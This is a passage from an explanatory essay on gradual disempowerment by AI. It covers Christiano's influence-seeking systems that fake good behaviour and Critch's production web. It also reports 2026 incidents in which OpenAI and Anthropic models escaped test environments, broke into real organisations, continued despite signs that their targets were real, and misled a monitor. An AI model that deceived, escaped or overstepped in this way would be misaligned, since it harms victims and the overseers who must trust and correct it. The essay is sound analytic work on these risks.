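By the end of the story, police are hiding their failures and suppressing complaints, though citizens never wanted this. Christiano presents his essay as an account of what happens if people fail to make AI do what they intend. The AI systems in his story are therefore misaligned, unlike the bank's lending system, which gave the bank the sound loans it wanted. His society is hard to tell from a Type 2 case in the early years, but it later fills with Type 1 failures that people can't see clearly enough to recognise.

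The essay's sudden scenario involves AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to score well, so its makers may not be able to tell it from one that pursues the goals they intended. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many goals could lead a system to seek influence, and only a narrow range of goals matches what developers intend. But developers change their systems gradually, and they might reach one that mostly does the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to fake good behavior.

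Influence-seeking systems would be useful and harmless as long as that brought them more influence. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack might then give some of them a reason to stop. Their failures would cause others, and people who had come to rely on automation could not restore order. This is a Type 1 risk because systems stop behaving as people intended and the destruction is obvious.

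The two parts of the essay are connected, however. A society that has given up its own skills is less likely to recover from a breakdown. Christiano also sees no clear boundary between a system pursuing a measure that no longer reflects the intended goal and a system that was never pursuing the measure. He also describes a breakdown without destruction, in which military leaders give an order to largely automated forces and nothing happens.

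### The production web

In Andrew Critch's production web story, competition drives companies to automate until they trade mostly with one another. Critch told several versions of it in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* to show that the details hardly matter.

The scenario has several versions, all of which end in human extinction. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another. In the original version, companies abandon ordinary banks for digital currencies, which leaves auditors with no records to follow. In a variant, the banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In a much faster version, automated organisations are covering the Earth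 with factories after little more than a year. Along the way, these organisations build huge numbers of free homes and give many existing homeowners cars, yachts and sometimes new houses so that the homeowners won't press for regulation.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Competition keeps the companies in the production web on course in the same way, so persuading or repairing a single company changes very little.

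The law is little help in the story either. Competition authorities judge companies by whether they harm consumers, and these companies sell excellent goods at very low prices. By the time board members suspect that the companies are merely appeasing people, nobody can prove harm in court.

Critch's stories illustrate this kind of robustness by reaching the same ending several times, but they can't test it because he wrote all the endings. He acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised standards instead of lowering them. The companies in the stories also have a hidden fault, in that their real goals depend on opaque settings left over from training, and people eventually realise that these goals conflict with human survival. A company that did what its owners wanted would presumably not use up their drinking water. Without that fault, competition could still push people out of decisions,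 but the stories would give much less reason to expect extinction.

Critch also gives an example in which a structural problem leads to an accident. Two countries that distrust each other set up systems to detect an attack and retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. A more reliable detector would make this less likely, and so would ending the standoff that made a single false alarm fatal. This is a Type 1 failure, although each country may have seen its own system as making it safer.

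### A model of who decides

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) state part of the argument mathematically in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, a US non-profit research institution. They use social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

A decisive coalition is a set of members who get their way whenever they all agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. On a committee of five that decides by majority, each of the ten possible groups of three is a minimal decisive coalition. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They describe three mechanisms by which AI could change these features. The committee examples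 below are invented to illustrate them.

Under human disenfranchisement, people still make every decision that reaches the committee, but fewer of them take part. If software takes over the work of two committee members and the city abolishes their seats, three people remain and any two of them can decide, so there are three minimal coalitions instead of ten.

Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the group that decides. The table shows what happens if the five people stay and AI members join them, each with one vote.

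| AI members added | Votes needed for a majority | Minimal coalitions made up only of people | People whose support the AI members need if they all vote together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 of 10 | Not applicable |
| 2 | 4 | 5 of 35 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 of 126 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 of 462 | 0 |

With four AI members, the five people can still win a vote without them, but only if all five agree. With six, the AI members can decide alone. Each new seat might seem a small change, especially if the AI members usually vote sensibly. The danger is greatest if the AI members all vote the same way, which is plausible if they are copies of one model.

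The remaining mechanism is AI agenda control, in which AI affects which options people get to consider. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three because people would not know about the options that AI had excluded.

Suppose the original five committee members must choose one priority. Two rank roads first, then libraries, then policing; two rank libraries first, then policing, then roads; and the fifth ranks policing first, then roads, then libraries. In a vote between two options, roads beat libraries by 3 to 2, libraries beat policing by 4 to 1, and policing beats roads by 3 to 2. So if only two options reach the committee, whoever selects them can make any of the three win. The members vote freely and honestly, and any three of them can still outvote the other two, so the loss is visible only to someone who also considers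 the option left out.

Moon and Boudreaux find that their model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That definition describes how concentrated power is, but not who holds it. Three generals who must all agree would satisfy it, as would a jury that must be unanimous. To know whether people have lost control, an observer must also check whether the coalition contains any people.

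The end state is a result within the model and does not show that any society is heading there or how quickly it might arrive. The model also works best where a decision has definite participants and a rule for combining their votes. The members of a market or a culture are harder to list than those of a committee, though Moon and Boudreaux say their measures apply to a wide variety of decisions.

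Irreversibility also needs a separate argument, because a committee can in principle change its own rules. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives practical reasons to doubt that people could recover control. AI systems in charge would have to decide to give power back. Even if they did, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be complicated and expensive. These reasons are plausible but informal, and they do not follow from the mathematics.

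### A city's budget office

An invented city shows how these mechanisms could work together. The 14 analysts in its budget office draft one budget a year. A finance committee of five elected members can change the draft before adopting it by majority vote.

In the first year, the office lets an AI system forecast the city's revenue. The analysts' forecasts were wrong by 4% in a typical year, and the system's are wrong by 1%. The city no longer has to close libraries every spring to cover a shortfall.

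In year four, the system takes over checking each department's requests. It compares them with past invoices and finds $12 million of double counting. The departments start using AI to write their requests, which become more accurate but much too long for anyone to read. When analysts retire, the city doesn't replace them, since there is little left for them to do.

By year seven, committee members are tired of arguing for weeks over a single draft, so they ask the system for finished budgets to choose from. It compares thousands of balanced budgets and submits the three that score best on residents' satisfaction, repair times and the city's credit rating. The committee now chooses in an afternoon, but it never sees a budget that scores badly on those measures, whatever else that budget might achieve.

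During a bad winter in year ten, road crews run out of salt while they wait for the committee's monthly meeting. The council then makes its fourth delegation, which lets the system move money between departments and sign contracts during the year, and the crews don't run out again.

In year thirteen, with an election coming, the committee insists on its own budget, which balances only because of imaginary savings. Lenders raise the city's interest rate. Voters then amend the city's charter so that no budget can take effect unless the system certifies that it balances, and the rate comes back down. Before this fifth delegation, any three committee members could pass a budget, but now they also need the system's approval.

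Three years later, a new mayor wins office by promising to move $40 million a year from road building to home care for the elderly. All five committee members support her. The system drafts the budget they ask for, but the draft fails certification. According to the system's forecast, home care will cost more than the money available within four years, and existing contracts already commit much of the road money. Both points may be correct, but the two remaining analysts have never built a budget and cannot check them, and the departments' systems rely on the same forecast. The committee can only choose one of the three certified budgets or let last year's continue with the system's adjustments, and nobody else in the city can set a different budget.

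Some steps in this story are better supported than others. The system's power to block a budget follows directly from the charter rule. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues gives a reason to expect people to stop learning skills that AI supplies, though it does not describe budget offices. The claim that the three scores would crowd out other aims applies Christiano's argument to a city. The story assumes without argument that the city never pays for a few independent analysts as insurance. If it did, the mayor could get a second opinion.

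The voters could also repeal the charter rule, but then nobody could vouch for the budget, and lenders would probably charge more for the uncertainty. The city could avoid that by borrowing analysts from a neighbouring city, if one still trained them.

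## Would markets, elections or well-behaved AI prevent this?

The city that lost control of its budget had sixteen years to notice, regular elections and a forecasting system whose predictions may well have all been right. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument doubt that a whole society would fail to use such advantages. Some expect AI to be adopted slowly enough to leave time for corrections. Others expect AI to warn people, or dividends to replace wages. A few doubt that the outcome would be bad at all.

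### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed societies only as fast as people could rebuild their work around them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they expect slow effects even if the technology keeps improving quickly. Before a new ability makes much difference, developers have to turn it into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to change, and people can intervene at each stage.

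Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

Those numbers are now old, and software companies have moved much faster. Narayanan himself notes that within about a year, many of them have come to let AI write nearly all their code. He was commenting on a chart of how far AI has automated tasks, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where the line for the fourth level of automation is rising. Few other organisations are as eager to automate, so hospitals and tax offices will probably take much longer. Still, the change in programming suggests that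 an organisation can rearrange its work within a year or so if it is eager enough.

Narayanan doubts that the chart points to an upheaval. Its fifth level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at zero. He expects the trend to resemble the one in software, where companies still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects people to hand AI any task they can specify and to keep the essential work in between, which is hard to specify. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he still expected the larger effects to take decades, "not months or years".

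His opponents mostly dispute his timetable. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, begins by disputing the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a view common among people who work on AI safety, in which superintelligence transforms the world very soon after it arrives. If that view is right, society has less time to correct anything, but Type 2 risk exists even if it is wrong. The country that handed over hiring, lending and lawmaking did so over twenty years, a pace slow enough to fit the view that AI is a normal technology.

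Time helps only if people correct old mistakes faster than they make new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a slow institution is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious. An institution that slow to modernise would probably also be slow to remove a bad system. They also say that competition in legal services and scientific research is so strong that competitors use the productivity gains from AI to try to outdo one another, which does little for society. The 100 firms that all delegated and ended up worse off had much the same problem.

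Narayanan has since added a condition to the thesis. In a keynote talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defended it "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Commenting on Anthropic's chart, he called the human bottleneck essential for staying in control and said full self-improvement could upset the balance.

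So he and Kulveit's group both think people keep control partly because the work can't go on without them, but they disagree about how long that will last. Software companies may provide early evidence. Their engineers are a real bottleneck only if they can still explain a release that AI wrote and refuse it, rather than approving everything because there is too much to read.

### Advisers that tell the truth

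A society with aligned AI would have help that no earlier society had. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. Each could ask a truthful, superintelligent assistant whether the current course would cost them their power, and presumably none of them wants to lose it. They are few enough to negotiate, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. Because the change would be gradual, they could also study it as it happened and respond with better tools than anyone has today.

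Agreements are easier to keep when firms deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the gains and losses of the 100 firms recur every year, and each firm promises to hold back from delegating for as long as all the others do. A firm that breaks the promise gains $2.95 million in the first year. After that, every firm delegates and loses $2 million a year, including the one that broke the promise. Breaking it pays only if the firm values next year's money at less than about 60% of this year's. An honest adviser could do this calculation for every firm, and most firms would keep the promise.

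A firm close to bankruptcy would not put off delegating decisions to AI, because next year hardly matters to it, and neither would a minister who faces an election in the spring. An adviser loyal to such a client may correctly recommend delegating now. Once that client delegates, its competitors' advisers recommend the same, and better advisers notice the change sooner. Excellent advice to each competitor can therefore lead all of them to delegate faster.

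Agreements also have to divide the benefits. In a reply to Davidson, one of Kulveit's co-authors noted that there is usually no obviously correct way to do this, and that shrewder advisers might just bargain harder. The co-author also imagined leaders who knowingly accept a century of wealth and power, after which their AI does as it pleases. Others would then feel pressure to accept similar deals, because if they lost everything in the near term they couldn't influence the distant future.

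Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, adds that it isn't enough for some people to take good advice. If half the relevant officials let their assistants negotiate a treaty to protect oversight of AI, and the other half think the treaty is stupid, the race continues. He suspects there is a "law of conservation of wisdom": an AI that serves people's wishes cannot supply wisdom they lack. Someone who doesn't want to question a cherished belief can have an assistant that respects that wish. Developers could build assistants that press people to think harder, but those assistants would change their users as well as serve them.

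Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thinks individual selfishness is enough protection. He argues that shareholders, board members and heads of government don't need a treaty to keep their power if they ask a capable and honest AI for advice before losing it. Their rivalries may be very wasteful, but he sees no reason why that would put machines in control.

Kulveit answers that leaders have less control than it seems, because a prime minister serves the state at least as much as she directs it. He parodies a future AI adviser that politely confirms the country is on course to lose control and that only a massive reform of government would help. The adviser then says it can't give advice on destabilising the government, because that would be illegal, and offers some mental health tips. An AI loyal to the president personally would give franker advice, but it would also bring the country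 closer to dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals.

Davidson guesses that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of every human is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But he finds it much more convincing that most people would gradually lose power while a few owners and leaders kept theirs, without anyone setting out to seize it. That concession matters more for Type 2 risk than the disagreement, because most people today would reject a society run by a few dozen people, even if they were human and well advised.

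Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. In his story, around 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the companies' models for customers. People come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the distant future. A few still pay for candid ones, but most dismiss the warnings as attacks on their status. The AI is somewhat misaligned but never seeks power. Davidson found the case more convincing than he had expected. It also suggests tracking which assistant people choose when a candid one and a flattering one cost the same.

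### Living from capital

If automated companies come to do most of an economy's spending, Davidson would say it matters who owns them. If people do, the companies' purchases of chips and electricity ultimately benefit human shareholders, who could take the money out and spend it on something else. People would then still control the economy, even though they had lost their wages.

AI systems might earn money for themselves, but Davidson doubts they would keep much of it. As long as an AI earns more than its computing costs, somebody has a reason to run another copy, and competition among the copies pushes their pay down towards those costs. If they still earned good wages, governments could tax more than half and give the money to people. People who know nothing about investing could also let an AI manage their savings.

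Davidson accepts that this would leave economic power with the small share of people who own substantial capital. Everyone else would depend on taxes, and therefore on the goodwill of voters and governments. There is some historical precedent for such goodwill. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that slaves, women and other groups with little power gained better treatment mainly because powerful people came to think these groups deserved it. Britain paid heavily to end the slave trade. In a far richer world, generosity would also cost the rich less.

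Ngo's history seriously challenges the claim that people are safe only while they are useful, but doesn't refute it. The groups he mentions all did work their societies relied on, and he names anti-colonial movements as a possible exception, since they imposed consequences for mistreatment. He also worries that a small elite with advanced AI might hold power indefinitely and treat people much worse than most dictators can, because nobody could overthrow it.

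Kulveit replies that owners are vulnerable too, because shares are worth something only as long as a state enforces property rights, and a state funded by AI has less reason to please its citizens. Davidson objects that property already depends entirely on the state, so it is unclear why the end of wages would make matters worse. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that people who can work have something to fall back on. A nurse whose government confiscates her $50,000 in savings still has her salary. But if hospitals no longer employ nurses and she lives off $1 million in shares, the government can leave her with nothing, and she can't go on strike.

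Formal ownership has failed to preserve influence before. David Duvenaud, another co-author, gave Robert Wiblin the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings also went from absolute rulers to figureheads. Kulveit adds that Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king no longer decides how to use it.

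The royal examples are less gradual than they sound. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688, so later kings had good reason to give way peacefully. The aristocrats are a better example of gradual change, but many of their families stayed rich for generations, and they had no superhuman adviser telling them to invest in industry.

Good advice is of little use to people who can't act on it, as Davidson's critics pointed out. When they wrote, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, where much of the new wealth might arise. But the same rules would probably exclude AI systems too, so they favour rich people over poor people more than they favour AI over humans.

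Whether owning capital can replace wages will depend on how many people own it before their wages fall, and on how governments treat people whose income they can cut. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 its governor roughly halved the payment to help with a budget deficit, even though Alaskans could still vote and work.

### Whether measurable goals win

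In a 2019 essay, Paul Christiano predicted that institutions would drift towards goals with quick, countable results. About two years later, Ngo found too little support for this prediction and debated it with Christiano at length.

Ngo argued that useful technologies tend to do more good than harm and that people tend to restrict clearly disastrous uses, so anyone who predicts a slow catastrophe has to explain why neither would be true of AI. He also did not see where the pressure toward such a catastrophe would come from. Police forces and government offices barely respond to public opinion as it is, and politicians ignore most of what economists tell them about raising growth. The biggest technology companies have enormous cash reserves, so they can afford to pass up a profit, and governments can punish them if they cause serious harm. He thought economies depended mainly on innovation,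 which is hard to measure.

Christiano replied that he wasn't predicting fiercer competition. He said that organisations that pursue measurable goals are already more successful, and that AI will make those goals even easier to pursue relative to others. Ngo objected that a firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. Christiano pointed out that staying in business and earning money over many years are also measurable goals.

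Much of their exchange concerned what goals AI systems would learn. Ngo argued that a system would need a broad understanding of the world to hide police failures from citizens who were looking for them. Such a system could also follow a vague instruction like "make the city safer", so its developers wouldn't have to give it a crude target.

He also distinguished the quick, easy feedback that developers use in training from the slow, laborious checks made after a system is in use. Thousands of researchers might spend years studying the effects of a powerful system, and a system never trained on such studies would not have learned to fool them. Christiano expected the gap to be smaller, because developers could plausibly collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans for training and would look for any method that also did well on the slower checks. He argued that both kinds of feedback measure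 how things look to people rather than what people really want, which they can hardly define.

Neither of them won outright. Ngo ended up more sympathetic to the argument than he began. Christiano said his story was probably unrealistic in several ways. He thought developers would most likely find ways to make AI pursue goals that are hard to measure, and that his story described what might happen if they failed.

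Institutions can still choose the wrong goals for an obedient AI. A health ministry that asks such a system for shorter waiting lists will get them. Even if the system reports that patients now spend less time with their doctors, the ministry may carry on because voters can see only the waiting lists. This is a Type 2 risk, since the AI does what the ministry wants. Ngo's doubts about pressure also apply, because a ministry that ignores public opinion has little reason to pursue a statistic.

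Police work would be a good place to test who is right. Crime surveys ask people whether they have been victims, so they also capture crimes that were never reported to the police. It would support Christiano if recorded crime fell much faster than crime measured by the surveys wherever police forces adopted AI, while Ngo's confidence would look more justified if the two fell together.

### Who judges the result

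Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He says people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Aligned AI might handle hard problems so much better that people would get more of what they want by letting it decide, and refusing to let it could then be a grave mistake.

Calling the result bad requires a standard, and the definition of Type 2 risk uses the judgment of the people who took the first steps. The weakness of this standard is that people may reject a society that is better than their own. Most Europeans in 1700 would have been appalled by a country where anyone may leave the church and women vote, but few people now think they were right. Their disapproval explains why they would have wanted to prevent such a society, but it doesn't show that they should have.

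The people who live in the later society could judge it instead, since they know it from experience and nobody at the start does. But Kulveit points out that culture largely shapes what people want, so whoever produces the culture helps determine what people will approve of. If AI systems write most of what people read and hear, people's contentment is weak evidence that the systems have served them well. The same doubt applies to some degree to people today, who also learned to approve of the present from the culture around them.

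Another approach is to ask what people would endorse if they knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully about them. AI researchers call one version of this coherent extrapolated volition. It could reject both the prejudices of 1700 and the happiness of a manipulated population. But nobody can observe what people would endorse under these conditions, and the answer may depend on how they reason. Kulveit notes that people's values conflict, and he suspects that reasoning from them could lead to almost any conclusion, including very bad ones. Someone who rejects a clever argument because its conclusion is repellent may be wiser than someone who accepts it.

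These standards all concern people's values. Whether people still have the power to choose is a separate question, and it is easier to answer without deciding what they should want.

| | People can still change the arrangement | People can no longer change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Their values have stayed the same** | They regret a policy and reverse it | They regret it and are stuck, like the city with its budget |
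| **Their values have changed** | They live differently from their ancestors and could go back | They are content, but could not go back if they wanted to |

Europeans changed their values after 1700 but kept the power to choose. A country that came to regret religious freedom could still abolish it. In the new mayor's city, by contrast, voters knew what they wanted but couldn't get it.

The hardest case is people who are content but have lost the power to choose, because they arguably miss nothing they have lost. If their contentment rested on a mistake, they would have trouble discovering it, since they depend on the same systems for their information. Even if they did discover it, they would be unable to correct it. Their contentment would be more reassuring if they could leave the arrangement and chose not to.

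Davidson's case for handing over decisions is strongest where people can take them back. Someone who gives a lawyer power of attorney may get better results than by acting alone, and can cancel the arrangement if the lawyer does badly. But a legal right to cancel isn't enough if nobody is left who can do the work, as in the city's budget office. People who keep doing the work to stay in practice will make some decisions less well than AI would. Anyone who trusts aligned AI as much as Davidson does may think that keeping people in practice isn't worth those worse decisions.

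## What happens after a visible failure?

In the summer of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. These were Type 1 failures, because neither company had wanted the break-ins and each eventually identified which model was responsible and when it had acted. The companies made many repairs within weeks, but several break-ins had gone unnoticed for months, and some of the repairs gave AI more work.

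### Three sets of break-ins

In July, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, the models got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign that the agent had altered any public models.

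Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports.

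Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using the internet in its research systems, then resumed this work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced these measures on 18 August, when the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

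OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. It found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open. In one case, harmful software that the model had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests the day it found the first signs of a problem. It also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Most training had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

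The remaining case involved a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into the portal after it couldn't get some of the data it was looking for. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government set up a taskforce, opened a forensic investigation and planned to move the data to a newer platform.

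Most of the Medicare dates below come from government emails, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline. The other dates come from the companies.

| | Hugging Face | Three organisations | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | April at the earliest | 18 June, US time |
| Developer knew | By 21 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
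| Developer told the victim | By 21 July, after the victim had found the break-in itself | 27 July, though it could not reach one of the three | 10 September |
| Public knew | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | 30 July | 24 September |

### From event to repair

In all these cases, people could trace an event to a particular system, find the company responsible and ask it to change something, though not always in that order. Hugging Face shut the intruder out before anyone had said whose it was, and Anthropic identified its own models before the victims knew anything had happened.

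They could also start repairs without settling who was to blame. Anthropic's outside partner had built the tests, both firms had failed to check the connection, and the models had continued despite signs that their targets were real. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It asked its partners to verify before each test that the environment was sealed, to tell the models which systems were off limits, and to monitor them during the test.

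People can also search for break-ins. After its first review, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' work for signs of internet access. Anthropic reports that the scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then examined, and found no further cases of similar severity. Investigators could run this search because the models had left logs and because nearly everyone agrees that breaking into a stranger's database is wrong. A similar search in the country that handed hiring, lending and lawmaking to AI would mostly find applications that the systems had handled well.

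These repairs took time and money, but a large company could afford them. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Experts estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

### How visible were the failures?

Hugging Face was the only victim known to have noticed its intruder. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had seen nothing, and Australia is investigating why government systems there failed to detect the agent. OpenAI had also missed chances to prevent the July attack. In its technical report, it acknowledged several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

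The developers found most of the other break-ins because the Hugging Face attack made them look. If Hugging Face had missed its intruder too, the Medicare breach might still be unknown. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Finding a failure did not always lead to a quick warning. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but took another four weeks to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company told the Australian government it had been "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI sent the warning to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Such a delay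 would be more dangerous if the failure affected a hospital or a power grid rather than a statistics website.

Even a deliberate search can miss something. In August, while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth break-in that its first review had missed. The break-in dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for more than six months.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they thought everything was simulated. It then reran parts of the incidents with clearer signs that the targets were real. Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful software, often carried on anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in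 a biased way and taken reckless actions to finish their tasks, and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs.

The right repair depends on why the failure happened. Closing the internet connection would have prevented these break-ins, but it would not make a reckless model safe to use in work that requires the internet. Monitoring can also fail. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the tool to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Other safeguards, including those on Anthropic's released models, would have blocked the incident.

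Outsiders still depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, with access to records and staff. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was more limited. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

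METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but as a result the public cannot check much of the reasoning.

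### What incident databases count

Public databases make failures easier to compare. The AI Incident Database collects reports of incidents, and the OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents and hazards from news coverage. Totals such as the one Grey and Segerie reported are still hard to interpret.

The monitor's entry on Anthropic, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), shows why. It is dated September, although it covers break-ins between April and July, and it omits the one in January. Its AI-generated summary attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments, which is only part of Anthropic's later explanation. Anyone tallying entries by month would therefore put the harm in the wrong month, and a tally by cause would probably list it under faulty setup.

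The entry also combines break-ins at three organisations. Counted the same way, OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations might add a single entry, while another method could add one for each victim. A rising total could mean that systems had become more dangerous, that more people were using them, or that reporters were paying more attention.

To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how often systems work without incident. Anthropic's first review is a rare source of such data. It found the three original incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Databases built from published reports cannot provide even a limited rate like this one, which applies only to hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet and so reveals little about ordinary use.

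AI incident databases miss failures that nobody notices or reports, and they do not cover harm from systems that work as intended. If a bank's AI wrongly refuses a loan, the customer may complain and an editor may record the case. But there is no incident to record when the AI approves a sound loan and the last experienced human lender retires. The number of recorded incidents in a country could fall every year while its people lost control of lending.

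### Wider caution

A failure can make people more careful about AI in general. The clearest evidence is that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents its routine checks had missed. OpenAI also quickly stopped again in September, after another research model reached the internet without permission. It halted training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

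During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found several ways out, which the company said it had closed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had meanwhile found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this by late October.

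The heads of both companies called for slower development across the industry. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a good sign, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees the companies will keep giving themselves enough time. President Trump agreed with China's president to share information on AI dangers but also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

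Some of the caution came before the incidents. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April because it was producing them faster than it could check them. Around the same time, it began moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. So a company can slow down without a public failure, although Anthropic had already found faults in its own training.

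It is less clear that any of this helps with Type 2 risk. The repairs concern where agents can go, how closely developers watch them and how well they behave, but not how much of a society's work people should hand to agents that behave well. Slower development might help indirectly by giving schools, courts and voters longer to adapt, but there is little sign of a slowdown yet. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast over the past year as before. Because that estimate covers a whole year, it can't show whether the pace changed after the calls for a slowdown in September.

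### Repairs and further delegation

Repairs can also speed up Type 2 change by removing a good reason to refuse a system. Suppose a hospital group can save $2 million a year by letting AI order its medicines. The system has a 10% chance each year of a serious failure, which would cost $30 million even with pharmacists ready to take over. The expected loss is $3 million a year, so the hospitals refuse. When the developer reduces the chance of failure to 1%, the expected loss drops to $300,000 and the hospitals accept.

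Given those figures, they are right to accept, and patients are safer with the repaired system than with the original. But the repair allows AI to take over the ordering from pharmacists. A developer that fixes every fault people complain about will gradually remove most of their reasons for keeping the work for themselves.

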